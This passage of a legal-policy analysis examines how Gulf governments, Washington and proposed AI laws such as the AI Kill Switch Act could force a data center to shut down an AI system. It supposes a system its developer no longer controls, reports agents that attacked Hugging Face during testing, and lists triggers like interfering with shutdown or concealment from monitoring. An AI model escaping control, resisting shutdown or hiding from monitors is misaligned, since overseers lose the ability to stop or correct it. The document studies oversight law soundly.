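| Investor, such as MGX | Vote its shares, press the directors or withhold new money | Run the developer with a minority stake |

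The federal government has similar influence over the network. Its investment authority holds more than half the shares of e& and du, the country's two main carriers. A federal regulator supervises both under the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority's *Federal Law by Decree No. 3 of 2003* (2003). If both carriers cooperated, isolating a building would be much easier than in Virginia, where many firms run fiber to the same site.

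An owner can instruct a company faster than a government can issue a decree, but the instruction isn't a legal order to the tenant. The directors also have duties to the company itself. G42's shareholders, including Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, could object if managers exposed the group to a huge claim for political reasons. Khazna's managers would probably obey Sheikh Tahnoon first and soon afterward ask for a written government order, which would protect them from the tenant's claims.

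### The Saudi king's emergency powers

In Saudi Arabia, Article 61 of the *Basic Law of Governance* (1992) lets the king declare a state of emergency, general mobilization or war, and leaves the detailed rules to other legislation. There is no equivalent of the vote by the UAE's seven rulers. The law also makes the king the final authority over the executive, the courts and the making of regulations.

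Article 62 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law is more useful for a shutdown. It lets the king take urgent measures against a danger that threatens the kingdom's safety or territory, the security or interests of its people, or the work of state institutions. He doesn't first have to declare an emergency or get the cabinet's approval. *Basic Law of Governance in Saudi Arabia*, a summary in the official encyclopedia Saudipedia, says the power covers "any urgent measures". If the king wants the measures to continue, he must arrange this through legislation, but the article sets no deadline for doing so.

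The wording of article 62 easily covers an order to close a data center, and the king could issue one within hours. In March 2020, for example, King Salman ordered a nationwide night curfew that began within a day of the announcement. There is no documentation of how officials would apply article 62 to a technology company.

Article 18 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law lets the state take private property only in the public interest and for fair compensation. Article 82 allows the Basic Law's provisions to be suspended only temporarily, as in wartime or a declared emergency. An urgent measure under article 62 therefore doesn't by itself cancel the duty to pay for property that the state takes. An order to stop using the chips for a short time might not count as taking them, and article 18 would then give the cloud company little help. The kingdom's expropriation law covers land and buildings, so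 it provides no obvious procedure for valuing computers.

### The Saudi regulator and Humain

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission regulates Saudi telecoms and cloud companies. Under its cloud rules, a provider that controls a data center in the kingdom must register, and providers must remove unlawful content when the authorities tell them to. Saudi telecoms law also allows fines and the suspension of services for violations.

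The Commission could use these powers against a cloud company that broke the rules, but a company doesn't necessarily break them by hosting an AI system that its developer no longer controls. Running such a system is also different from storing unlawful content. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis for ordering licensed carriers to cut the data center's connections, especially if the system were attacking Saudi networks.

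The Saudi government may find it simpler to shut down a data center through ownership than through a legal order. The Public Investment Fund, the state's sovereign wealth fund, established Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, to build data centers and AI models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs both the company and the fund. If Humain ran the site, he could have its managers shut the site down as a business decision and issue a government order the same day. The fund also holds most of stc, the largest Saudi telecoms company.

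If Humain only supplied the building, an American tenant would still control the computers, as at a Khazna site. Humain's managers could cut the power but would probably face a contract claim. They would need a government order for the same reason as their counterparts in Abu Dhabi.

### Qatar and Bahrain

The smaller monarchies have comparable powers but involve their parliaments slightly more. Article 69 of Qatar's constitution lets the emir declare martial law by decree in exceptional cases defined by statute, and take urgent measures against threats to the country's safety. He must inform the Shura Council, the legislature, within fifteen days.

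Bahrain's king can declare martial law or a milder "state of national safety" for up to three months, and needs the National Assembly's consent to extend either one. King Hamad declared a state of national safety in March 2011 during mass protests and ended it that June. Either declaration would support far-reaching orders, though neither constitution mentions data centers or computer networks.

### Contracts, foreign partners and the courts

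On November 4, 2017, Saudi Arabia's King Salman created an anti-corruption committee under the crown prince, with power to arrest people and freeze assets regardless of existing laws. Authorities began detaining princes and businessmen that night, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. The royal court later said that settlements had recovered more than 400 billion riyals, or about $107 billion. The episode gives companies that depend on the Saudi government reason to doubt its written property guarantees.

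The targets in 2017 were mostly Saudis, whereas Gulf regulators were more patient with a foreign technology company in 2010, when they wanted access to encrypted messages on BlackBerry phones. On August 1, the UAE's regulator announced that it would suspend the phones' data services on October 11. After negotiations, it dropped the plan three days before the deadline. The Saudi regulator ordered carriers to block BlackBerry's messaging service that August. The service failed for a few hours, and the regulator then allowed it to continue during talks. Both governments could have cut the service much sooner and for longer, but they chose to negotiate.

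The same incentive is stronger in AI, because both countries want American companies to spend tens of billions of dollars there and depend on Washington for chip licenses. The war has already made it harder to attract that spending. OpenAI, which officials had presented as the first tenant of Abu Dhabi's planned 5-gigawatt complex, still hadn't signed a lease there by September 2026, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article. A government that closed an American data center on weak evidence would give other tenants another reason to stay away. This restraint would mostly disappear if Washington asked for the closure or the danger were obvious.

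Courts are a weaker limit. The UAE's constitution lets people complain to the courts about violations of their rights, and federal courts hear administrative disputes with the federal government, but judges generally decline to review acts of sovereignty. In Saudi Arabia, the Board of Grievances, a system of administrative courts, can cancel unlawful decisions by agencies such as the communications regulator. But a 2007 law bars it from hearing cases about acts of sovereignty, which would probably include an urgent measure by the king.

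A company could therefore plausibly challenge a regulator's suspension or a landlord's breach of contract, but it would have little chance of persuading a local judge to suspend a ruler's security order within days, as a judge in the United States or Germany might. Its realistic remedy would be compensation, through negotiation, arbitration or a claim under an investment treaty.

### The test case in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

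Suppose the 300-megawatt site were near Abu Dhabi, with a state-linked company as the landlord and the emirate's fund holding the shares in the developer. The president could call the landlord, the utility and the fund at once. The fund couldn't make the developer stop, but the landlord and the utility could cut the site's power from outside. The site would then have only the cloud company's generators.

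The government would do better to send the cloud company a written order first. A decree-law could provide one within a day, without the factual conditions that martial law requires. The order should cover only the developer's system and last a few days, which would make it easier to defend as a restriction on property rather than a taking. The cloud company would probably comply to stay in the government's favor. If it didn't, police could bring in engineers to disconnect both the grid supply and the generators, as the firefighters did in March.

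The legal path is shorter in Saudi Arabia, because the king alone could issue the order under article 62. He would have to judge that the danger threatened the kingdom or its people's interests. An AI system that endangered only American hospitals would not clearly meet that condition, but a Saudi court would be unlikely to overrule him. If Humain were the data center's landlord, the crown prince could have its staff at the substation, ready to cut the power, before the cloud company received the order.

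An order from either government would bind the cloud company's local branch and anyone working on the site, but the developer in California could ignore it and run another copy of its model in Texas. Abu Dhabi's fund could threaten to withhold its next investment, which might persuade the developer's directors to comply, though probably not before the Texas copy was running.

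## What if the owner, the operator and the data center are in different countries?

A data center's host state and its operator's home state can both issue binding orders about the same machines. The host state can send police to the site to enforce its order. The home state can't, but it can punish the company at home and order head-office staff to shut the machines down remotely. If the two governments disagree, the outcome depends largely on who holds the passwords and on whether a branch or a separate subsidiary runs the site.

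International law accepts both kinds of order, because a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do anywhere. But in the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. An American marshal therefore can't enter a data center in Abu Dhabi and disconnect it without the UAE's permission.

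### Branches, subsidiaries and staff

American sanctions normally bind "U.S. persons", which means citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, anyone inside the United States, and companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches. A branch is an office of the same company, so an order to a cloud company in Seattle also binds its branch in Frankfurt.

An American company's foreign subsidiary is a separate company under the host state's law, and most US sanctions programs don't bind it. The main exceptions are the Cuba and Iran programs, which also cover foreign companies that Americans own or control. Congress required this for Iran in 2012.

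Even when a subsidiary is free to act, its American parent is usually barred from approving or supporting what it does. American engineers who work for the subsidiary are still personally bound by the sanctions. It is also illegal under IEEPA to cause another person to violate sanctions. In 2017 the Singaporean company CSE Global and a subsidiary agreed to pay about $12 million because their dollar payments for work in Iran had passed through American banks.

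Export controls work differently because they apply to an item wherever it goes. An Emirati company that resells a controlled American chip may need a US license, just as an American company would.

The host country's courts don't have to give effect to another country's orders. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan property, including deposits at American banks' foreign branches. A Libyan state bank sued Bankers Trust in London for $131 million held there. In 1987 the English High Court ordered Bankers Trust to pay, because English law governed the account and the American freeze didn't excuse nonpayment. A Dutch court went further in 1982, ordering Sensor Nederland, the subsidiary of a Houston company, to deliver its equipment or pay a daily penalty, even though Washington had tried to stop American-owned companies abroad from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

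### Companies that cut off customers

Technology companies have sometimes cut off more people than sanctions clearly required. In October 2019 Adobe announced it would close every account in Venezuela, citing an executive order that froze the Venezuelan government's property but did not ban dealings with ordinary Venezuelans. Three weeks later it obtained an American license and reversed the decision. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself.

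The Nayara Energy case involved European sanctions, an American supplier and an Indian customer. The EU sanctioned Nayara, an oil refiner, on July 18, 2025, mainly because the Russian company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to business done there. They could therefore cover a European subsidiary of Microsoft, but they don't obviously forbid an American company from serving an Indian one from outside Europe. Microsoft cut off its services to Nayara anyway. Nayara complained that the decision rested "solely on Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported.

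Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an order restoring the services, arguing that Microsoft had breached its contract. The court notified Microsoft of the case on July 28. Microsoft restored email, Teams and other services on July 30, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). The judge then closed the case and let Nayara return to court if the problem recurred, so the court never decided whether European sanctions could excuse a breach of contract in India.

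The case suggests that a cloud company may obey a foreign order even where the order does not strictly apply, and that the customer's own courts can sometimes reverse the result within days. But Microsoft only had to restore accounts, and a judge would find it harder to make a company restart an AI system that another government had called dangerous.

### Export licenses and chips already in the Gulf

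American export licenses for the Gulf have come with conditions on who may use the chips. A license that Microsoft received in 2024 for a site in the UAE required it to keep out personnel who were from countries under American arms embargoes or who were on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted parties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). In November 2025, Commerce let the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* lists "rigorous security and reporting requirements" as a condition of the approvals but does not describe them. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, has urged the department to publish the requirements. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a license requires its holder to shut down on request.

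A U.S. Commerce Department rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, lets Emirati government agencies and certain companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license, so there is no longer a license to revoke for them. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) lists the American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. G42 and its affiliate Core42 also qualify, but only until April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies by then or obtain a new approval. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

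Commerce could withdraw these privileges quickly. The July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect without public comment, four days before it was published. Commerce can also stop a shipment at any stage and, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, revise, suspend or revoke an individual license "without notice".

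Revoking an export license does not shut down chips that are already installed. The license authorizes the export, so once the company has lawfully completed it, there is usually nothing left to revoke. The license holder would lose future deliveries and, if the Commerce Department drafted the order broadly, spare parts and software updates, but a large site could run for months without them.

Commerce has more power over illegally exported chips, because its regulations forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. Officials evidently had this in mind in May 2026, when they clarified that overseas companies with Chinese parents still needed licenses for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) added that, "until further notice", it did not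 require genuine data center operators to stop using or servicing chips. That qualifier implies that Commerce believes it could order them to stop.

The department can also issue a temporary denial order to prevent an imminent violation. Such an order typically bars the target from using American items and bars everyone else from servicing them. Commerce imposed denial orders on Aeroflot and other Russian airlines in April 2022. The airlines lost lawful access to parts and maintenance, but many of their aircraft kept flying inside Russia, where nobody enforced the orders.

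### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, brings the Commerce Department closer to controlling how installed chips are used. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license if an overseas data center starts supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The data center's owner or operator may be the one who needs the license, even long after the original sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule treats the change of use as a transfer within the foreign country, even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original export.

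The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that the Commerce Department uses to rate chips. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The test site has the equivalent of about 265,600 H100s.

The rule is more lenient toward data centers that already supplied such customers. They have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", which threatens their future chip deliveries but does not shut down the chips they already have. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about the legality of past deployments contestable.

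In the test case, the developer is American and has used the site all along, so the rule doesn't apply. Commerce could write a similar rule for AI systems that their developers no longer control, or send the cloud company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Commerce would still have to identify an export or a transfer, and it is hard to describe running the same system for the same customer on the same chips as either.

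### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, but it would rarely affect a shutdown because it applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex, which now concern Cuba and Iran. The EU adopted it in 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya. Companies covered by the statute need the European Commission's authorization to comply with a listed law, even indirectly, and can sue to recover losses that the listed laws cause.

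The statute covers companies incorporated in the EU, including subsidiaries of American companies. It doesn't cover an American company's EU branch, because the branch is part of a company incorporated elsewhere.

In the leading case, Telekom Deutschland terminated its telephone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, in November 2018, soon after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the EU's blocking statute applied even though no American official had ordered the termination. If the evidence suggests that a company cut off a customer to comply with the listed sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. A national court can annul the termination, but it must consider whether annulment would burden the company disproportionately. Telekom Deutschland's parent earned about half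 its revenue in the United States.

If the test site were near Frankfurt and Washington ordered a stop under a new IEEPA emergency, the annex to the EU blocking statute would not list that order. The cloud company's German subsidiary could therefore comply without breaching the statute, though it might breach its contracts. The annex doesn't list the chip rules either. The Commission can add laws to it, but when it added the renewed Iran sanctions in 2018, the change took effect two months after its decision.

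### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that operates under another country's law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement under which Estonia keeps copies of government data in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without Estonia's consent.

Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar to private companies. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which foreign law would govern data and services hosted in the kingdom (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). The draft provides for three kinds of hub. A foreign government alone would operate a Private Hub (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*, 2025). Private operators would run Extended Hubs with a foreign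 government's backing. In a Virtual Hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to a blog (Across Africa News, *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, 2026).

Whether the promise would hold in an emergency depends on its legal form. If it appeared only in a Saudi statute, the king could change it by decree, and his urgent powers under article 62 of the Basic Law would probably override it anyway. A treaty with the foreign government would be stronger. Under international law, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty, so Saudi Arabia would owe the other government a remedy. But that remedy would come later and wouldn't stop Saudi police from entering the building.

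The host country's power to intervene would depend largely on the treaty's wording. The 1961 convention on embassies has no emergency exception, so firefighters need permission to enter one. The 1963 convention on consulates lets officials assume consent if a fire or other disaster requires prompt action. A data embassy agreement could follow either model. If it protected only the data and the premises, the host might still be free to cut the electricity supply from outside the site.

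A data embassy could make it easier for the home state to shut down a data center. If American law governed a hub near Riyadh under such an arrangement, Saudi Arabia would have promised not to apply its own law to the hub's services. If Washington then ordered the operator to stop, Saudi Arabia would find it much harder to justify an order to keep the machines running.

### Claims under investment treaties

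A foreign owner that loses money because of a host state's order may be able to claim compensation through an international tribunal. This requires an investment treaty between the host and the owner's home state, and the United States has none with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. An American cloud company might still qualify if it had invested through a subsidiary in a country that has one, such as the United Kingdom, which has had a treaty with the UAE since the 1990s.

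Most investment treaties forbid expropriation without compensation, including measures that leave the owner with title but destroy nearly all of the investment's value. They also promise "fair and equitable treatment", a standard tribunals apply to arbitrary decisions, broken assurances and serious procedural failures. A pause of a few days would almost never amount to expropriation, but a stop order without reasons, evidence or any later hearing might well breach the fair treatment standard.

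The state has two possible defenses. Some treaties contain an exception for measures needed to protect public order or essential security, and some newer ones let the state judge for itself what is needed. Even without an exception, the state can plead necessity under general international law. It must then show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it had not contributed substantially to the situation.

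Argentina used both defenses after its economy collapsed in 2001. LG&E, a Kentucky utility company, held shares in three Argentine gas distributors. Argentina had promised that the distributors' prices would be calculated in dollars and rise with American inflation. In January 2002 an emergency law ended both promises, and the peso soon lost most of its value. LG&E brought a claim under the treaty between the United States and Argentina, which had an exception for public order and essential security.

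In October 2006, the tribunal found no expropriation, because LG&E still owned its shares and the distributors were still operating. It found that Argentina had breached fair and equitable treatment by abandoning the promises that had attracted the investment. But it excused Argentina for the period from December 1, 2001, to April 26, 2003, when riots, mass unemployment and a succession of presidents had threatened the state's ability to function. Argentina owed nothing for losses in those 17 months. The tribunal awarded $57.4 million for losses outside that period in July 2007, more than five years after LG&E filed its claim.

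Another tribunal had reached the opposite result in 2005 on the same crisis and treaty. It rejected Argentina's defense and awarded the American company CMS $133.2 million. A review committee later found legal errors in the tribunal's reasoning but had no power to overturn the award on those grounds.

Under the LG&E tribunal's reasoning, a host state that closed a data center during a proven emergency might owe no compensation for the period of the emergency, but it would have to lift the order or start paying once the danger had passed. The defense would be much weaker if it rested on a disputed belief, as in the test case, because the state must prove that the peril existed. In either case, an award would come years later and would not decide whether the machines ran in the meantime.

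### A stop order from Washington and a contrary order from Abu Dhabi

Suppose the test site is near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. president orders American companies to stop running the developer's system. The UAE government thinks the danger is exaggerated and issues a decree-law requiring the cloud company to keep the site fully running.

IEEPA fits this version of the case better than the Texas version. The Emirati landlord has a property interest in the site, and because the machines are abroad, the president can argue that the threat is largely foreign. The developer would reply that the threat really comes from its own engineering in California.

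| Who | Does the American order bind them? | Does the Emirati order bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's American head office | Yes | Only through its staff and property in the UAE |
| Its Emirati branch | Yes, as part of the same company | Yes |
| A separate Emirati subsidiary | Usually not, but its parent may not help it | Yes |
| American engineers at the site | Yes, personally | Yes |
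| The subsidiary's other engineers | Usually not | Yes |
| Landlord and electricity utility | No | Yes |
| Developer in California | Yes | Not in practice |

If head-office staff can manage the machines remotely, the American order would probably take effect first. An engineer in Virginia could shut down the system within minutes of being told to, and Emirati police could not stop her. The UAE could prevent this only by cutting the site's outside connections beforehand and running the system with local staff who had the passwords.

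A subsidiary would give the UAE a better chance. In 1965, under pressure from the US Treasury, the American parent of Fruehauf-France told the French company to abandon a contract for truck trailers bound for China. The French directors sued, and a Paris appeals court approved a temporary administrator, who took over the company and carried out the contract. Emirati authorities could likewise install a manager who answered to them. The American parent would then have to withdraw its software, credentials and staff, which might stop the site anyway.

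If a branch ran the site, the cloud company would break one country's law whatever it did. American courts may excuse a violation, or reduce the penalty, if a foreign law compelled it. The American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of foreign relations law limits this defense to those who would face severe punishment abroad and have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. An employee in Abu Dhabi who faced arrest would have a good claim to it, but the head office would have a weak one because its staff in Virginia could have obeyed the American order.

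The cloud company's customers could also sue. If their contracts gave jurisdiction to Abu Dhabi Global Market's common-law courts, they could cite the Bankers Trust judgment. The company had to provide its service in Abu Dhabi, where running the machines was legal and even required, so the American order would not excuse it unless the contract had a sanctions clause. Large American cloud companies usually insist on one.

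The UAE could also requisition the chips, and American export law might not forbid the transfer. The July 2026 rule lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a license, as long as all the end users are approved too. Commerce could remove the agencies from the list within a day. If it did so before the requisition, the transfer would need a license. If the UAE then took the chips without one, American companies could no longer lawfully service them. Commerce's order would not prevent Emirati engineers from keeping the machines on.

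## Would a law written for AI shutdowns work better?

A law written for AI could specify who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, and it could require companies to install the means to comply. South Korea and Vietnam already have such powers. As of December 4, 2026, the US Congress had several bills before it but had passed none. The most detailed bill would bind the developer in the test case but probably not the cloud company.

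### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an "emergency shutdown" since June 2020. Article 60 lets the head of any central government agency request one if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to anyone who develops or uses "intelligent information technology" or provides services based on it. In the official translation that Perez reproduces, the recipient must comply "in the absence of good cause". This makes the request close to a binding order, and an agency head could probably send one within hours.

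The trigger covers only physical harm. An AI system that emptied bank accounts would not meet it. The disputed loss of control in the test case would meet it only if officials could show that someone was about to get hurt. The developer could also argue that its disagreement about the danger was good cause to refuse.

Article 60 might cover the cloud company as a user of the technology or a provider of services, but it doesn't mention data centers. The same Act has a separate article on promoting data centers, according to the contents list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2020), so legislators could have named them in article 60.

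The law also does not require companies to be able to carry out a shutdown. The science minister can only recommend that they prepare for one. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to carry out an emergency shutdown, which suggests that the method was still unsettled more than five years later.

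### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on March 1, 2026. Under article 12, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a temporary suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility for stopping AI in any national law he examined.

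Article 12 applies only after a serious incident. In the test case, Vietnamese officials would have to argue that the loss of control was itself the incident. Article 35 lets the authorities suspend a system that poses a risk of serious harm, but it is a transitional rule for systems that were already running when the law took effect, so it probably wouldn't cover the developer's newest system. It also expires after 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Neither article clearly covers a cloud company that only rents out chips.

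### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez looked for stopping provisions in laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies written mainly to govern AI. For each provision, he recorded whether it gave a public authority power to order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required a system to be built so that someone could stop it. He also recorded what the halt applied to, such as a running system, a service or a product on the market.

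The seven instruments with binding provisions are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations and California's AI Transparency Act. Several do little to stop a dangerous system. California's law requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The Chinese regulations let officials suspend a service, mainly to control information. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation, and the EU law gives that task to the companies using the system. The Commission's power under article 93 covers a model's availability on the market.

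The figure of seven out of forty somewhat understates what the law contains. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and about ten are voluntary standards or company policies, which couldn't bind anyone.

Perez's finding about infrastructure matters more for data centers. Someone could halt an AI agent at the model, at its connections to outside tools, or at the servers, chips or power supply. He found that none of the instruments in force covers the last three. He left out general laws such as police acts and the Defense Production Act, so officials may still have power over a data center. The finding means only that legislators who wrote laws specifically for AI left the building and its machines to other laws.

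### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The table follows the text published by Lieu's office (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

| Clause | What the bill provides | In the test case |
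|---|---|---|
| Covered system | An AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million | A frontier system would probably qualify |
| Covered company | One that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year | The developer, if it sells access, but probably not the cloud company |
| Trigger | An incident outside structured testing: interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from monitoring, or loss of control | Loss of control, if officials find that it has happened |
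| Decision-maker | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Could decide within hours |
| Measures | Proportionate action, including stopping the model from running, ending users' access or shutting the system down | Any of these, if proportionate |
| Preservation | The company must keep the weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it has obeyed | Investigators could later check who was right |
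| Review | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with a decision within five days, and a petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | The petition to the Secretary would not suspend the order |
| Penalty for disobeying an order | Up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing | More than the site's estimated rental revenue of $12 million a day |

This trigger fits the test case far better than those in the older statutes, because officials would not need to find a shortage, a foreign threat or a danger to the power grid. The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and it doesn't require harm to have occurred. The bill would also give the Justice Department a clear legal claim, which it now lacks, for an injunction against a developer that refused to stop.

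The bill's wording has gaps. A system released this year earned nothing last year, so its developer could argue that it doesn't meet the revenue test. A court would probably count revenue from all the developer's covered systems, but the text isn't explicit. The bill might not cover a system that the developer used only internally, because a covered company must make the technology available to others. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University paper's example, which adapted a licensed model for cyber operations, would be too small to be covered.

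The exclusion for testing is more surprising, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied to the incident the bill's supporters cite. Officials would reply that testing stops being structured once the agents escape. The definition of red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, supports the officials' reading because it requires "a controlled environment", but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

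A cloud company that only rents out chips is probably not covered by the bill, but one that sells a developer's model through its own service might be. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definition of a covered company every year. Congress could remove the doubt by naming data center operators in the bill.

By early October the bill had at least eleven cosponsors, including two Republicans, but the House had not voted on it, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of the AI bills then before them to advance.

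### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

Three broader proposals would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4.

| Proposal | Status | Main controls | In the test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by two House Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies, safety standards and emergency orders to halt a model | An emergency order could stop the system |
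| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Could come too late for a system already in use |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Outside verification organizations, but no binding federal safety standards | Depends on whether the power to block covers running systems |

The SAFE AI Act would help most. One of its sponsors said it would allow officials to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The evaluators would test models before both internal and external use, so they might already have the evidence that officials lack in the test case. But the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while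 most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If the evaluators also started only then, the Secretary would have to make decisions without their help in the meantime.

Hashim and colleagues describe controls on AI models and their developers, but mention no duty for a data center operator to switch off a customer's system. If the developer defied an order under any of these bills, officials would probably still need a court or an older law to make the cloud company switch the system off.

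None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September would have let Washington block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

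### The Boeing 737 MAX order

American aviation law already works the way a shutdown law might. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia, bringing the total killed to 346. Three days after the Ethiopian crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model. It acted on preliminary evidence, as Perez notes, before investigators had finished.

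The FAA can issue an emergency order without notice if it believes that air safety requires immediate action. The order takes effect at once, and anyone with a substantial interest in it has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. In the Boeing case, the order bound the airlines, so the government did not have to rely on the manufacturer. An AI order that worked the same way would go to the cloud company as well as the developer.

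In November 2020, after 20 months, the FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. Before flying the planes again, airlines had to install new flight control software, test a sensor system, make a test flight with each aircraft and give their pilots new training. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting.

The FAA had advantages that an AI regulator would lack, and officials in the test case have only a disputed belief to act on. The FAA's engineers had certified the aircraft, two crashes had shown that something was wrong, and other countries had already grounded the plane.

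### The case for a dedicated power

One supporter of the bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, points out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems. This is probably the best argument for new legislation, because existing powers such as export control letters can restrict a product but can't make a company install a shutdown mechanism in advance. Another supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, says the bill would help business, because developers that can stop their agents will release them faster and win more customers.

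A clear statute would also make an order easier to defend in court. A president who used the Defense Production Act would have to persuade a judge that "allocate" includes leaving chips idle, while a Secretary acting under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to show only that the incident had occurred and the response was proportionate. Utilities and cloud companies might also cooperate sooner if Congress had plainly approved such orders.

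### Misuse and mistakes

The same clarity would help an official who wanted to punish a company. A federal judge has already found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the officials who decide and those they consult are all presidential appointees, and the bill requires no independent expert to confirm the danger. The Secretary must report to Congress on every order, but the bill sets no deadline.

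Anthropic's draft bill would guard against misuse by having a judge in Washington decide. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The test case would not meet this threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today.

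A dedicated shutdown law with strict conditions could limit the government's use of older statutes. In the steel seizure case, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman partly because he had bypassed procedures Congress had laid down. A developer could likewise argue that officials who can't meet the new law's conditions may not use older statutes instead. Congress could prevent this by stating that the new power leaves existing ones intact, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause.

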